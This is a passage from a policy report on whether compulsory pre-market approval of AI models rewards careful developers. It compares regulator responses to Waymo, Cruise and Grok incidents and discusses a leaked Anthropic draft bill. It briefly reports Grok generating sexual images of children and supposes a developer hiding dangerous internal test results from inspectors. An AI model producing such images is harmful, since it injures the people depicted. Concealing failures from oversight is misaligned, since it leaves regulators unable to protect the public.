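Compulsory approval could help a developer reach the market first because of its safety work. Suppose developer A finishes a model in January but has kept poor safety records, so it needs five months to satisfy the reviewers. Developer B finishes an equally good model in February and needs two months. B starts selling in April and A in June. If each month of delay costs $50 million in profit, as in the example at the start of the report, A makes $100 million less than if it had launched in April with B. Without an approval rule, A would have started selling a month before B.

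A developer that expected to pass first would have reason to want such a rule. Yet a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers, which leaked in October, was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now, and that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. If he is right, the draft is evidence against both Anthropic's claim to want strict rules and the suspicion that it wants them to raise its rivals' costs. The company may value its freedom to release models more than any advantage it would gain from a review.

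### When a regulator can change the race

| Case | Permit needed before sale? | Time from incident to restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo in California | Yes | 6 days |
| Cruise in California | Yes | 22 days |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | No | A few weeks |
| Grok in the European Union | No | No decision after more than 10 months |

The cases mostly fit the idea that regulation changes competition most when a company needs approval before it sells and people can see the harm and trace it to its source. Visible harm alone wasn't enough. Grok's images appeared in public on a network with the same owner, often in direct reply to the person who had asked for them. Few AI harms are easier to trace, yet Grok stayed on sale in Europe.

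Indonesia and Malaysia are a partial counterexample. Neither had approved Grok in advance, yet both cut it off quickly and obtained promises of better safeguards. Like California, they could stop a service before finishing an investigation. A permit requirement gives a regulator that ability, but so can an emergency power, which is why even the FRONTIER Act could matter in a crisis. A block also has to cover a market the developer needs, and X could do without Indonesia for three weeks more easily than Cruise could do without San Francisco.

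Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a stronger counterexample to the hope that needing permission to operate helps careful companies. The department shut out Claude over two limits on its use and welcomed Grok, whose maker had just let it produce sexual images of children. A government that controls access to a market can reward suppliers for whatever it wants, which may not include the safety of third parties.

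Harm also has to be common enough to measure. Regulators can compare Waymo's injury crashes with those of human drivers because both happen often, but deaths are much rarer. Americans suffer about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only three or four deaths over the 270 million miles in Waymo's analysis. That is too few to show precisely how much Waymo reduces the risk of death.

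Before the first AI catastrophe, a regulator would have no record of earlier ones to draw on, so it would have to decide whether to approve a model based on tests and what the developer disclosed about its own failures. Cruise's regulator learned about the dragging because there was a video and an injured woman. A developer that concealed a dangerous result from an internal test might leave no such evidence, so approval would protect the public only if inspectors could examine the developer's testing themselves.
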